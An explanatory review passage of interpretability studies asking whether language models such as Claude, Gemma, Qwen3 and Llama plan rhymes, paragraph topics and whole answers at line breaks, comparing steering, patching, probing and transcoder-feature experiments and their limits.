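In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features at the line break represented candidate words such as "rabbit" and "habit". The evidence from Gemma points more towards a record of the sound. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy from the last word of the first line, which contains the sound but not the next line's ending. If MLP layers at the newline turned this sound into candidate words, replacing their outputs should have changed some rhymes. Ma and Rui tried this and redirected none of 100 lines, though replacing only some layers might fail for the same reason that replacing three heads did.

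Maar and colleagues also tried to steer towards a particular word. After the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", they steered at the newline towards either "light" or "night", which both rhyme with "tight". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, less than they achieved with whole rhyme families. They suggest that plans for specific words may appear only in larger models. But they had only a handful of suitable prompts for computing the steering vectors, so poor estimates could also explain the weaker effect.

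A stored rhyme sound can still serve as a plan for the line. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards rhymes with "night", a second line that had begun "Soaring above where true joy" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering also changed the words before the rhyme, which could happen without the model having chosen "light" at the line break.

### Planning the answer to a question

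To test whether the method works outside poetry, Maar and colleagues wrote pairs of questions whose one-word answers take different articles, such as "an" for "elephant" and "a" for "whale". The model must choose the article before it writes the noun. The researchers added a steering vector at the question mark or at a token next to it.

In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made "a" more frequent and "an" less frequent, and steering towards a noun that begins with a vowel did the reverse. The noun itself was harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than questions that suggest that other noun do. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, but on neutral questions it worked best at the question mark in the Llama and Qwen models. Models that ignore the newline in couplets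 can therefore respond to changes at punctuation in another task. However, an article comes only one word before its noun, so choosing it requires planning much less far ahead than a rhyme does.

A smaller experiment tested a longer distance in Gemma-3-27B. It used arithmetic questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", so the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number. For questions with the answer 1, steering at the question mark changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. For questions with the answer 3, it changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%.

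For the question about the keys, the model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt, the model never answered "1", so steering must have affected the number through more than the choice of verb. This is evidence that the model planned its answer to this question. But there were only ten test questions for each answer, and if the keys question was among them, it alone accounts for 9.3 of the 9.4 percentage points for the verb. The model's behavior on the questions with the answer 1 looks more like improvisation, in which it chooses the verb separately from the number.

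### Why would a rhyme sit at the newline unused?

Ma and Rui attribute unused rhyme information to *passive attention accumulation*. Heads at the newline may attend to "fright" because its meaning or part of speech helps predict the first word of the second line. Their output can also include the word's sound if the matrix W_V preserves it.

Another possible cause is the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe. At the end of the second line, a model needs heads that retrieve the rhyme sound. The same heads run at every token, including the newline, and may copy the sound there as a side effect.

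Breadcrumbs and pre-caching, the two explanations of Wu and colleagues, both concern information that later tokens do use. They therefore bear on Gemma-3-27B more than on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The difference between them lies in the training signal. If ℓ_j is the prediction error at token j and θ_i stands for the model's weights as used at token i, the signal is

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

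Only the terms with j > i can produce pre-caching, and myopic training removes them.

For Gemma-3-27B, pre-caching seems the more natural explanation. Some of its attention heads at the newline attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word, and the exact sound of "fright" helps little in predicting "and". But the researchers did not compare Gemma-3-27B with a myopically trained version, so this is an inference.

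Results for ordinary text suggest the opposite. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and got a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training thus kept 94% of the improvement that comes from seeing earlier tokens (1.93 of 2.05 points), without any preparation for later ones. But Rofin and colleagues found that code and other formal structure often accounted for the Gemma 2 features with an unusually large effect on later predictions relative to the next one. Averages over general text may therefore be weak evidence about verse, which also has a strict form.

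Storing information that no later token reads could also make next-token prediction worse, since the same vector has to do both. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) measured this interference in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. They trained models with an additional step after every token, so that one vector stores information for later and another makes the prediction. At 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control model with the same additional step but no separation reached 2.410, so the separation itself accounts for only 0.020 of the improvement. If the interference is that small in general, training puts little pressure on a model to remove a spare copy of a rhyme from the newline.

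## If the line break does not decide the rhyme, what does?

In most open-weight models, the end of the first line decides the rhyme. A study that traced features in Qwen3 models found that the models retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of that line only when the second line is nearly finished. Qwen3 is also one of the families in which replacing the newline vector had almost no effect. Two papers on smaller models also found no sign of a rhyme plan at the line break, although the first originally presented its result as a replication of the Claude finding.

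### How Qwen3 finds its rhyme

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen traced features in five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, and both studies used the same kind of graph. However, the Qwen3 transcoders are not cross-layer, and each imitates a single MLP layer.

Like Maar and colleagues, they require both forward and backward planning. A model's representation of a word must cause the model to write that word at least two tokens later and to write a context that suits it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing the name. But the model would write "is" either way, so this is not backward planning.

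Some Qwen3 models can plan over a short distance. To write "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must first write "an". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active at "is". Hanna and Ameisen found that setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and that multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely. The transcoders can therefore reveal a plan in these models, which makes the transcoder result for couplets more informative.

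For the couplets, the researchers had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines and asked each model for the next line. They traced the causes of the last word in up to 100 successful rhymes per model. The larger models had a recognisable circuit. For "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and the model's reply "Hope flickers where the shadows laid," it works like this:

1. The model begins the second line with little planning.
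2. About halfway through, features for being near the end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line.
4. The heads bring the rhyme sound into the second line. Qwen3 represents it with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant.
5. The sound features raise the probability of words such as "laid". After the rhyme, end-of-line features make the model stop.

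The third step depends on how a head computes its raw attention score. Apart from a scaling factor,

s_ij = q_i · k_j

where q_i is a vector computed at the token that receives information (the query) and k_j is the key at the token that supplies it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the near-end features change the query and the end-of-line features change the key, so that the two match only when a rhyme is due.

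The researchers tested the circuit on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly. Setting the end-of-line features at the end of the first line to −5 times their normal value reduced rhyming from 100% to below 20% in the models with more than 0.6 billion parameters. Doing the same to the near-end features during the second line had a similar effect. When they boosted the near-end features early in the second line, the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

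A narrower test redirected the attention of only five heads from the end of the first line to the beginning-of-sequence token, which often acts as an attention sink. The rhyme rate fell less than in the feature tests but was still far below 100%, so these heads seem to carry part of the rhyme information.

### Does Qwen3 write toward the rhyme?

To change the rhyme itself, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the sound features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial, since even the larger model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering, and it meets the condition for forward planning.

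To test for backward planning, the researchers compared two versions of the second line, one written with steering toward a new rhyme and one without. They removed the last word from both and had the model complete them while steering toward the new rhyme. If the steered version had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have completed it with the rhyme more often. The model produced the rhyme about equally often for both versions.

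The new rhyme appeared in well under half of cases even with strong steering, so a better-prepared line had room to raise that rate, though the steering could have hidden a small benefit.

In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steering changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling would, but the changed words didn't suit the new rhyme any better. Maar and colleagues count such changes as evidence of backward planning, which helps explain why they call planning universal while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets.

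A few couplets showed more signs of planning. In some graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote the phrase "in the night". The researchers boosted features of this kind while the model continued fragments of children's stories. The model wrote the intended word in a coherent sentence, with context adapted to it, in only about 10% of cases. These features may help plan short phrases, but there is little evidence that they plan whole lines.

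The study is also limited because chat markers, rather than an ordinary line break within a poem, probably separate the two lines of each couplet. Its prompt is "Write only the next line of this rhyming couplet:", followed by the first line, and the model replies with the second.

### A spike just before the rhyme

Éric Jacopin is the sole author of both papers on smaller models. The first, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), repeated the Claude study's position sweep on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using public cross-layer transcoders. In the paper, "prolepsis" means an early commitment that later layers do not reverse.

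Gemma never rhymed when prompted with a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time after a couplet that showed the pattern. Jacopin therefore used four-line poems that stop just before the last word. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the "-out" rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 until the injection reached the last token of the prompt, where it jumped to 0.457.

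The original version of the paper called this last token the "planning site" and treated the spike as a replication of the Claude result. The two spikes have a similar shape, but Claude's was at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme, while Gemma's was immediately before the rhyme. A model that improvises would also show a spike there, because that is where it chooses the word. In a July revision, Jacopin claimed only that a single effective position exists and noted that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

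In the April paper, Jacopin also tried six other methods, including steering vectors and activation patching, and none produced the intended rhyme. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' success with simple steering in 23 models. A likely reason for the difference is that Jacopin steered and patched just before the rhyme, whereas Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

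### Three claims instead of one

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, a paper from September, divides the Claude result into three claims:

- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the line break before the line.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim can be true of a model that improvises, so only the other two are evidence of planning.

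The paper tests seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme sound. The models have between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 2B is the largest. As before, the prompt stops just before the rhyme. This table shows the probability of the injected word without steering and with steering at the best position and strength:

| Model | Transcoder features | Rhyme sound in the poem | Without steering | With steering |
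|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.482 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

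The best position was the last token of the prompt in six of the seven combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Only the first two probabilities are high enough to change what the model usually writes. In the last four rows, steering multiplies the probability by 4 to 157, but the word remains extremely unlikely.

The location of the spike has little to do with rhyme. When Jacopin injected random features into Gemma, each raised the probability of its associated word most at the last token. The rhyme features had a far larger effect, so they do contain something specific, but any feature that promotes a word will tend to work best right before the model writes a word.

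The suppressed features were also inactive at the last token in all seven combinations. Suppressing an inactive feature only pushes the vector in the opposite direction without removing any information, so these sweeps can't show what happens when a model loses its planned rhyme. In Claude, by contrast, the suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the line break.

For the third claim, Jacopin counted how many of all the active features at line breaks were associated with the coming rhyme. In Gemma, these made up 0.00% of the active features at line breaks and 0.28% in the middle of lines. In Llama, the shares were 1.02% and 2.06%. Jacopin states that the share at line breaks never exceeds the share elsewhere, but the paper's own table shows that it is slightly higher in three of the Qwen3 combinations, with the largest difference being 0.758% against 0.692%. These counts show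 no sign of a plan concentrated at line breaks, though they used only one prompt per combination.

### Steering a line that the model has yet to write

Prompts that stop just before the rhyme leave nothing to plan. In a further experiment, Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break after the third line, steered there, and let the model write the entire fourth line. The last two columns show how many lines ended in the injected rhyme sound:

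| Model and transcoder | Steered lines | Lines that begin with the injected word | Injected rhyme without steering | Injected rhyme with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Gemma wrote lines such as "Around the town, she went about." The intervention put "around" at the start of the line, but it still ended in the poem's own rhyme.

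The apparent increase from 21 to 38 comes largely from lines that end in "around" itself. Without those, the count rises only from 17 to 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin also applied a stricter count, which excludes all lines that contain "around". By that count, steering seems to eliminate the injected rhyme, with a fall from 17 lines to none. But only 17 steered lines lack the word at all, compared with 715 unsteered ones. At the unsteered rate we would expect

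17 × 17/715 ≈ 0.4

such rhymes, so a count of zero tells us very little.

The Qwen3 result is also weak evidence, because the injected word hardly ever appeared in its lines. In the other three rows, the intervention clearly affected the next word but not the rhyme.

We would expect this from the way Jacopin found the features. Jacopin compared the direction that each feature adds to the residual stream with the model's word embeddings, and selected the features that promote particular words. Such features resemble the *say "rabbit"* group in Claude, which acts immediately before the word. Activating one at the line break makes the model write the word at the start of the next line. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a plan in other kinds of features.

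### Replacing everything at the line break

Activation patching avoids this problem because it requires no features. Jacopin used pairs of prompts that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. He replaced the vector at the line break in one prompt with the vector from the other, at every layer, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The fourth line used the other prompt's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance.

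The vectors at the line break differed between the two prompts, so they contained some information about the word before, but Gemma made almost no use of it for the rhyme. The lines kept their own rhyme in 384 cases with patching and 357 without.

Gemma rhymed in only 28% of the unpatched lines, so even a complete transfer would probably have changed only a few hundred of the 1,260 lines, which is still far more than eleven. A test at the last word of the third line would have shown how many rhymes patching can change in these prompts, but Jacopin does not report one. Llama rhymed too rarely on these prompts to be included, so the result covers only Gemma.

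### Why do the studies disagree?

The next table lists the rhyme experiments. The sizes of the Claude models are not public.

| Study | Models | Method | Where the prompt stops | Effective position | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | Before the last word in the sweep; at the line break in 25 other poems | Line break | Injected word ends the line in 70% of cases |
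| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Steering with an edited description | At the line break | Line break, the only one tested | Works about half the time |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Swapping two word directions | After the first line | Unknown, as all tokens changed at once | One example |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Patching all layers | After the opening words of the second line | Last word of the first line; also the newline in Gemma-3-27B | At the newline, 67% in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% elsewhere |
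| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering vectors | At the newline | Last word of the first line; also the newline in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Usually close to the normal rhyming rate |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Transcoder features | After the first line | End of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of cases at 8B and 14B |
| Jacopin, April | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder features | Before the last word | Last token of the prompt | Probability of 0.46 and 0.78 in the main examples |
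| Jacopin, September | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Transcoder features | Before the last word | Last token in six of seven combinations | Probability of 0.48 and 0.85 in two, below 0.01 in five |
| Jacopin, September | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B | Transcoder features | At the line break | Line break affects the next word only | No clear change in rhyme |
| Jacopin, September | Gemma 2 2B | Patching | At the line break | No effect at the line break | 0.9% of lines, against 0.3% without patching |

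**Prompt design** explains part of the April result, because when a prompt stops just before the last word, intervening at its final token can easily change that word. But the prompt in the Claude sweep also stopped there, and intervening near its end had no effect. Prompt design also doesn't explain the differences between open models. Ma and Rui supplied the opening words of the second line and Maar and colleagues did not, but their results at the newline agree.

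**How the researchers found their features** better explains the contrast between the two sweeps. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs in Claude by tracing a completed couplet backward, while Jacopin selected features that promote rhyme words. Even within one model, Qwen3-0.6B, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. But the patching experiments, which use no features, also found almost no effect at the newline except in Gemma-3-27B. Hanna and Ameisen also traced backward from completed couplets, and mostly found features for sounds where Claude had features for candidate words. The models themselves therefore seem to differ.

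**Scale** fits the two ends of the table, since the Claude models respond at the line break and the open models below 9 billion parameters do so weakly or not at all. It doesn't fit Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-70B, which fall in between. The number of layers doesn't fit the results either. The April paper suggests, from a comparison of two models, that a model may need more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and uses the newline, but Qwen3-32B, with 64, and Llama-3.1-70B, with 80, do not.

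Size does affect how well a model rhymes. When Ma and Rui replaced the last word's vector in Qwen3, the rhyme changed in 1% of lines at 0.6 billion parameters, 15% at 1.7 billion and 42% at 4 billion. It is hard to tell where a model's rhymes come from if it seldom rhymes, so the failures in the smallest models are weak evidence about larger ones.

The role of **training** is harder to assess. The two open models with a strong newline effect are both from Google's Gemma family. Maar and colleagues found the effect in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of these models, so it doesn't depend on instruction tuning. But Gemma-3-12B lacks the effect, so being a Gemma model is not enough to produce it.

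Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan, because it always supplies the correct next word, even after the model has predicted a wrong one. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure, since the model then has to continue from its mistakes. That could help explain Claude's planning, but none of these studies tests it. The base versions of Gemma also came to rely on the line break without such training.

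## Do line breaks carry plans for anything besides rhymes?

Researchers can often recover the topic of the next paragraph from the double line break before it, which the models they test encode as a single token. But they have not shown that the model relies on that information when it writes the paragraph, and in most of the experiments the prompt had already named the topic.

### Moving the break into an empty context

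Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, asked Gemma 2 9B to write one paragraph about a first topic and another about a second, unrelated one. They used 20 pairs of topics and generated 50 texts for each. Their test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the first paragraph, and save the vectors at the double line break in every layer.
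2. Give a fresh copy of the model an empty prompt, which contains only the beginning-of-sequence token and a double line break.
3. Replace the vectors at that line break with the saved ones and let the model write.

The fresh copy receives neither the original prompt nor the first paragraph, so anything it writes about the second topic must come from the moved vectors. The researchers compared its output with the original second paragraph by converting both into embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a passage, and calculating the cosine distance between them (1 minus the cosine similarity). A smaller distance means a closer match.

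| What the fresh copy receives | Mean distance to the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.973 |
| Empty prompt and the paragraph's first token | 0.616 |
| Empty prompt and the paragraph's first two tokens | 0.303 |
| Moved vectors | 0.214 |

The second and third rows are needed because the last layer's vector largely determines the next token, which gives the moved vectors an unfair advantage over an empty prompt. The moved vectors still did better than the first two tokens of the real paragraph, so they contain information about more than the next token. But the paragraphs often began by naming their topic, so two tokens were enough for most of the improvement over an empty prompt. The difference between the last two rows is statistically significant by the researchers' test, though the test treats 1,000 texts from only 20 topic pairs as independent.

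Pochinkov and colleagues also tried a few dozen more complicated topics informally, and the results were worse. For "alternative energy storage", the model wrote about alternative energy sources such as solar and wind power. For recent findings in astrophysics, it wrote about recent advances in artificial intelligence.

### Decoding the break with a trained map

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, extended the test to more varied text. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million pieces from prompts that specified a type of text, a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. They then tried two ways of recovering each paragraph from the double line break before it. The first was to move the vectors into an empty context, as before.

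The second was a linear map trained on 100,000 examples:

ê = W z + b

Here z contains the normalised outputs of the attention and MLP layers at the line break, from the last 12 of the model's 28 layers. The result ê is an estimate of the next paragraph's embedding in SONAR, an autoencoder that converts a passage into 1,024 numbers and back into text. SONAR's decoder then turns ê into text.

For the last two columns of this table, GPT-4o-mini graded how well the recovered text matched the original:

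| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Moved vectors | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Trained map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full original context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The trained map usually recovers the subject but few of the details. One original paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The map produced a paragraph about a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019, while the moved vectors produced one about a conference with blanks for its year, date, location and field. Another original began "Understanding your migraine triggers", and the map's paragraph began "Understanding your migraine disorders". The moved vectors produced a paragraph about sleep.

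Moving the vectors worked much less well in the 2025 experiment than in the 2024 one. With the same embedding model, the similarity was 0.33 in an appendix of the 2025 paper, compared with 0.79 (a distance of 0.214) in the 2024 study. The 2025 language model was smaller, but the task was also harder. Revealing two tokens gave a similarity of 0.70 in 2024, while revealing five gave only 0.44 in 2025. The 2024 score was therefore high in large part because the paragraphs were easy to guess from very little information.

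Neither paper says much about whether the line break carries information about the length of the next paragraph. A blog post about the project, also titled *ParaScopes*, mentions only that the lengths of the generated texts were "quite correlated" for the methods that worked at all, though the prompts specified an approximate length for the whole piece.

### When does the next topic appear?

Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether the break is special by repeating the transfer with tokens up to ten places before and after it. They used Gemma-2-9B because Llama 3 merges a period and the double line break after it into one token. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 for tokens after it.

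The model thus seems to retrieve the next topic at the break and not before, which the researchers call myopic behaviour. The blog post adds that the break is just the first of many tokens to contain information about the new paragraph, since the tokens after it contain as much or more.

In a follow-up test, the researchers inserted a double line break into the text at the wrong place. When the break came five tokens before the end of the first paragraph, the vectors at the break gave a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph. This suggests that the break itself can trigger the retrieval, but the results varied a lot between texts, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't do so in general. A break in the normal position scored 0.62 in this test and 0.48 in the previous one, so the two sets of numbers are only roughly comparable.

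They also tested which layers matter, using a prompt that asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They again moved vectors into an empty context, but took the vectors for some layers from one version of the prompt and the rest from the other. The topic of the output depended most on layers 25 to 35 of 42. Changing the final layer had a separate, smaller effect, probably through the first word of the output. These results suggest that the vectors hold information about more than the next token, but they come from a single pair of topics.

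### Is the topic a plan or a copy of the prompt?

The prompt in the two-topic experiments specifies the topic of the second paragraph. Attention can copy this instruction to the line break, just as it can copy the sound of "fright" to the end of a line of verse. The topic is also immediately useful there, because the model must predict the first word of the new paragraph. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this would be a breadcrumb, not pre-caching. In some of the later tests, the researchers told the model not to name its topics, but the first word still depends partly on the topic.

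Moving vectors into an empty context is an intervention, but unlike the patching experiments with rhymes, it doesn't test whether the model uses the vector at the line break in the original context. In the empty context, that vector is the only source of information about the topic, so the model has to use it or write about something else. But in the original context, every token of the second paragraph can attend directly to the prompt. To test whether the model uses the vector there, an experiment would leave the prompt and the first paragraph in place, replace only the vector at the break with one from a text on a different topic, and check whether the second paragraph changes. Neither study reports this test, and most of the open models failed the equivalent test with rhymes.

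Like other probes, the trained map may guess the next paragraph from traces of the text so far. One could estimate how much of its score comes from this by having a separate model predict the same paragraphs. *Using Base LCM to Monitor LLMs*, a blog post on predicting a language model's output with a model that works on sentence embeddings, reports a cosine similarity of 0.53 for its predictions of the next paragraphs. This is close to the map's 0.55, but the two projects may not measure similarity in the same way.

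Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. By that definition, they found some planning. The blog post is more cautious and distinguishes *explicit steering*, in which a model represents where the text should end up, from *implicit steering*, in which it only follows learned patterns from one step to the next. It describes the evidence in Llama 3B as weak for explicit steering and relatively strong for implicit steering. This assessment seems right. Information about a paragraph's subject is also much less specific than information about its later words, which Ma and Rui could not reliably predict eight tokens ahead in ordinary text.

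### Predicting a whole answer from the end of the prompt

The same team also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the newline after the prompt. The decoded outlines had at least a related subject in 54% of cases, but only 24% had at least minimal overlap in details. For example, the decoder turned an outline about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis* into one about small dinosaurs. The prompt contained the title and the topics, so a person could have guessed more by reading it than the decoder recovered.

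This newline is a turn boundary between the user's request and the model's response, not a line break in running text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, also tested turn boundaries. They used the vectors at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first token of its response. For chat models, the last prompt token depends on the chat format. For base models, it was a colon in several tasks, as in "Continuation:".

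The researchers trained small neural networks as probes on four 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models and their base versions. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

| Property | Example of the task | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer a general question | – |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem | – |
| Which animal appears | Continue a story with a new animal character | 25% |
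| Which option the model chooses | Explain first, then answer | 20% |
| Whether the answer is correct | Answer a medical question | 50% |
| Whether its position on a statement fits the facts | Discuss the statement, then agree or disagree | 50% |

The probes did better than chance on all six. They also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less accurately. Within a model family, larger models gave better results. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions.

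Some of these properties are poor evidence of a plan. A model presumably doesn't plan to answer a medical question incorrectly, so a probe that predicts the error may just detect that the question is hard. A difficult mathematics problem usually needs more steps, whether or not the model has planned them. The choice of animal in a story is a better test because the first sentence, which might be about a car, doesn't usually determine which animal comes next.

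This problem is harder to avoid because the researchers always took the most likely token when generating responses. The response y therefore depends only on the prompt x, and so does any property g(y). A probe could predict the property from a sufficiently good description of the prompt, even if the model had made no decision. Probes trained on a different model's vectors for the same prompts would help to distinguish a decision from a description of the prompt.

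The probes' accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model first plans globally, then writes locally, then returns to its plan. But they trained the probes on the end of the prompt and applied them unchanged to later tokens, so the dip may only mean that the middle tokens hold the information in a different form. The study has no interventions, and the researchers leave open whether the model uses the information the probes find.

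### When the line break is what the model predicts

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Here the line break is the output of the computation, and the study looks at the information the model needs just before it.

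If the line has i characters so far, the next word needs n characters including the space, and the maximum width is k, the model should break the line when

i + n > k

One test prompt has a line width of 50 characters and stops after "also called", with 42 characters in the last line. The next word is "aluminum", which with the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so Claude should predict a line break. In a version about tin, the space and the word would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the word fits.

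Claude receives only tokens, not these numbers. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the approximate lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents this count as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream. Ten features cover the curve, and each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55.

The width k is available at the earlier line breaks, where other features represent the number of characters since the line break before. The newline token is thus a summary position, although what it records is the length of a line and not its meaning. Certain attention heads then compare the width with the current count. A circle gives a simplified picture of how this works. If the angle θ stands for a number of characters, and the head rotates the count by a small angle δ, the attention score is

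s = cos(θ_i + δ − θ_k)

The score is highest when i is slightly smaller than k, so the head attends to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads with different values of δ together give an estimate of the characters remaining. If the model stored each number along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i × k, which grows steadily and has no peak near the end of the line.

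This mechanism also complicates the account of attention sinks. For the first few tokens of a line, some of the heads that count characters attend only to the last line break. They then spread their attention over other tokens. Even if the value vector at the line break is the same each time, the share of attention it receives indicates how far along the line the model is.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that holds the running character count, which made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count at the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt with the average vector for a different count, and this changed whether Claude broke the line. Neither intervention changed the width stored at the earlier line breaks.

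Changing the text provides evidence about the stored width. In records of code changes, the characters "@@" mark a place where counting might start again. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the insertion disrupted Claude's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

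Claude's choice of a line break before "aluminum" may or may not count as planning. Features for "aluminum" are active at "called" and help cause the line break. Claude thus seems to represent the word two tokens before writing it and to choose the token in between accordingly, which resembles backward planning. But "aluminum" is also the obvious candidate for the token right after "called", and the line break only delays it, so Claude needs to look no further ahead than in ordinary next-word prediction.

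Researchers can examine the same task in open models. Gurnee and colleagues published feature graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) uses similar fixed-width text with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it labels only the tokens between line breaks, so it concerns the running count, not what the line break stores.

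## Does a feature mean the same thing on a word as on a comma or a line break?

A feature can stand for the same thing on a word and on a line break, but what it does there depends on the rest of the text. Claude also seems to have separate features for a word it is about to write. Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku active at the line break after "grab it," although the text hadn't mentioned a rabbit. The label could mean that the poem is partly about rabbits, that Claude plans to end the next line with "rabbit," or only that the word has become more likely.

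"Position" here means a token's structural role, such as ending a clause or a line, not its index in the prompt. In "John hates parties," the comma is the fourth token. Adding a ten-token introduction would make it the fourteenth, but it would still end the clause about John.

### Three things people call a feature's meaning

A label like "rabbit" could describe the text that activates a feature, the content the feature carries, or its effect on later computation. These can differ because a sparse autoencoder gives each feature two directions. The encoder direction e_i determines when feature i is active, and the decoder direction d_i, multiplied by the feature's strength f_i, is what the feature adds to the reconstructed vector. Researchers often identify a feature with d_i alone, but Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat it as the pair of e_i and d_i.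 They compared e_i with the embeddings of all tokens to see which tokens activate a feature, and d_i with the unembeddings, the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens, to see which tokens the feature promotes.

In Llama-3.1-8B, features that respond to a recognisable group of input tokens were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features that promote a recognisable group of output tokens were almost absent in the first layers but made up more than half of the features in the last layer. A label based on tokens may therefore describe the inputs that activate an early feature or the outputs that a late feature promotes.

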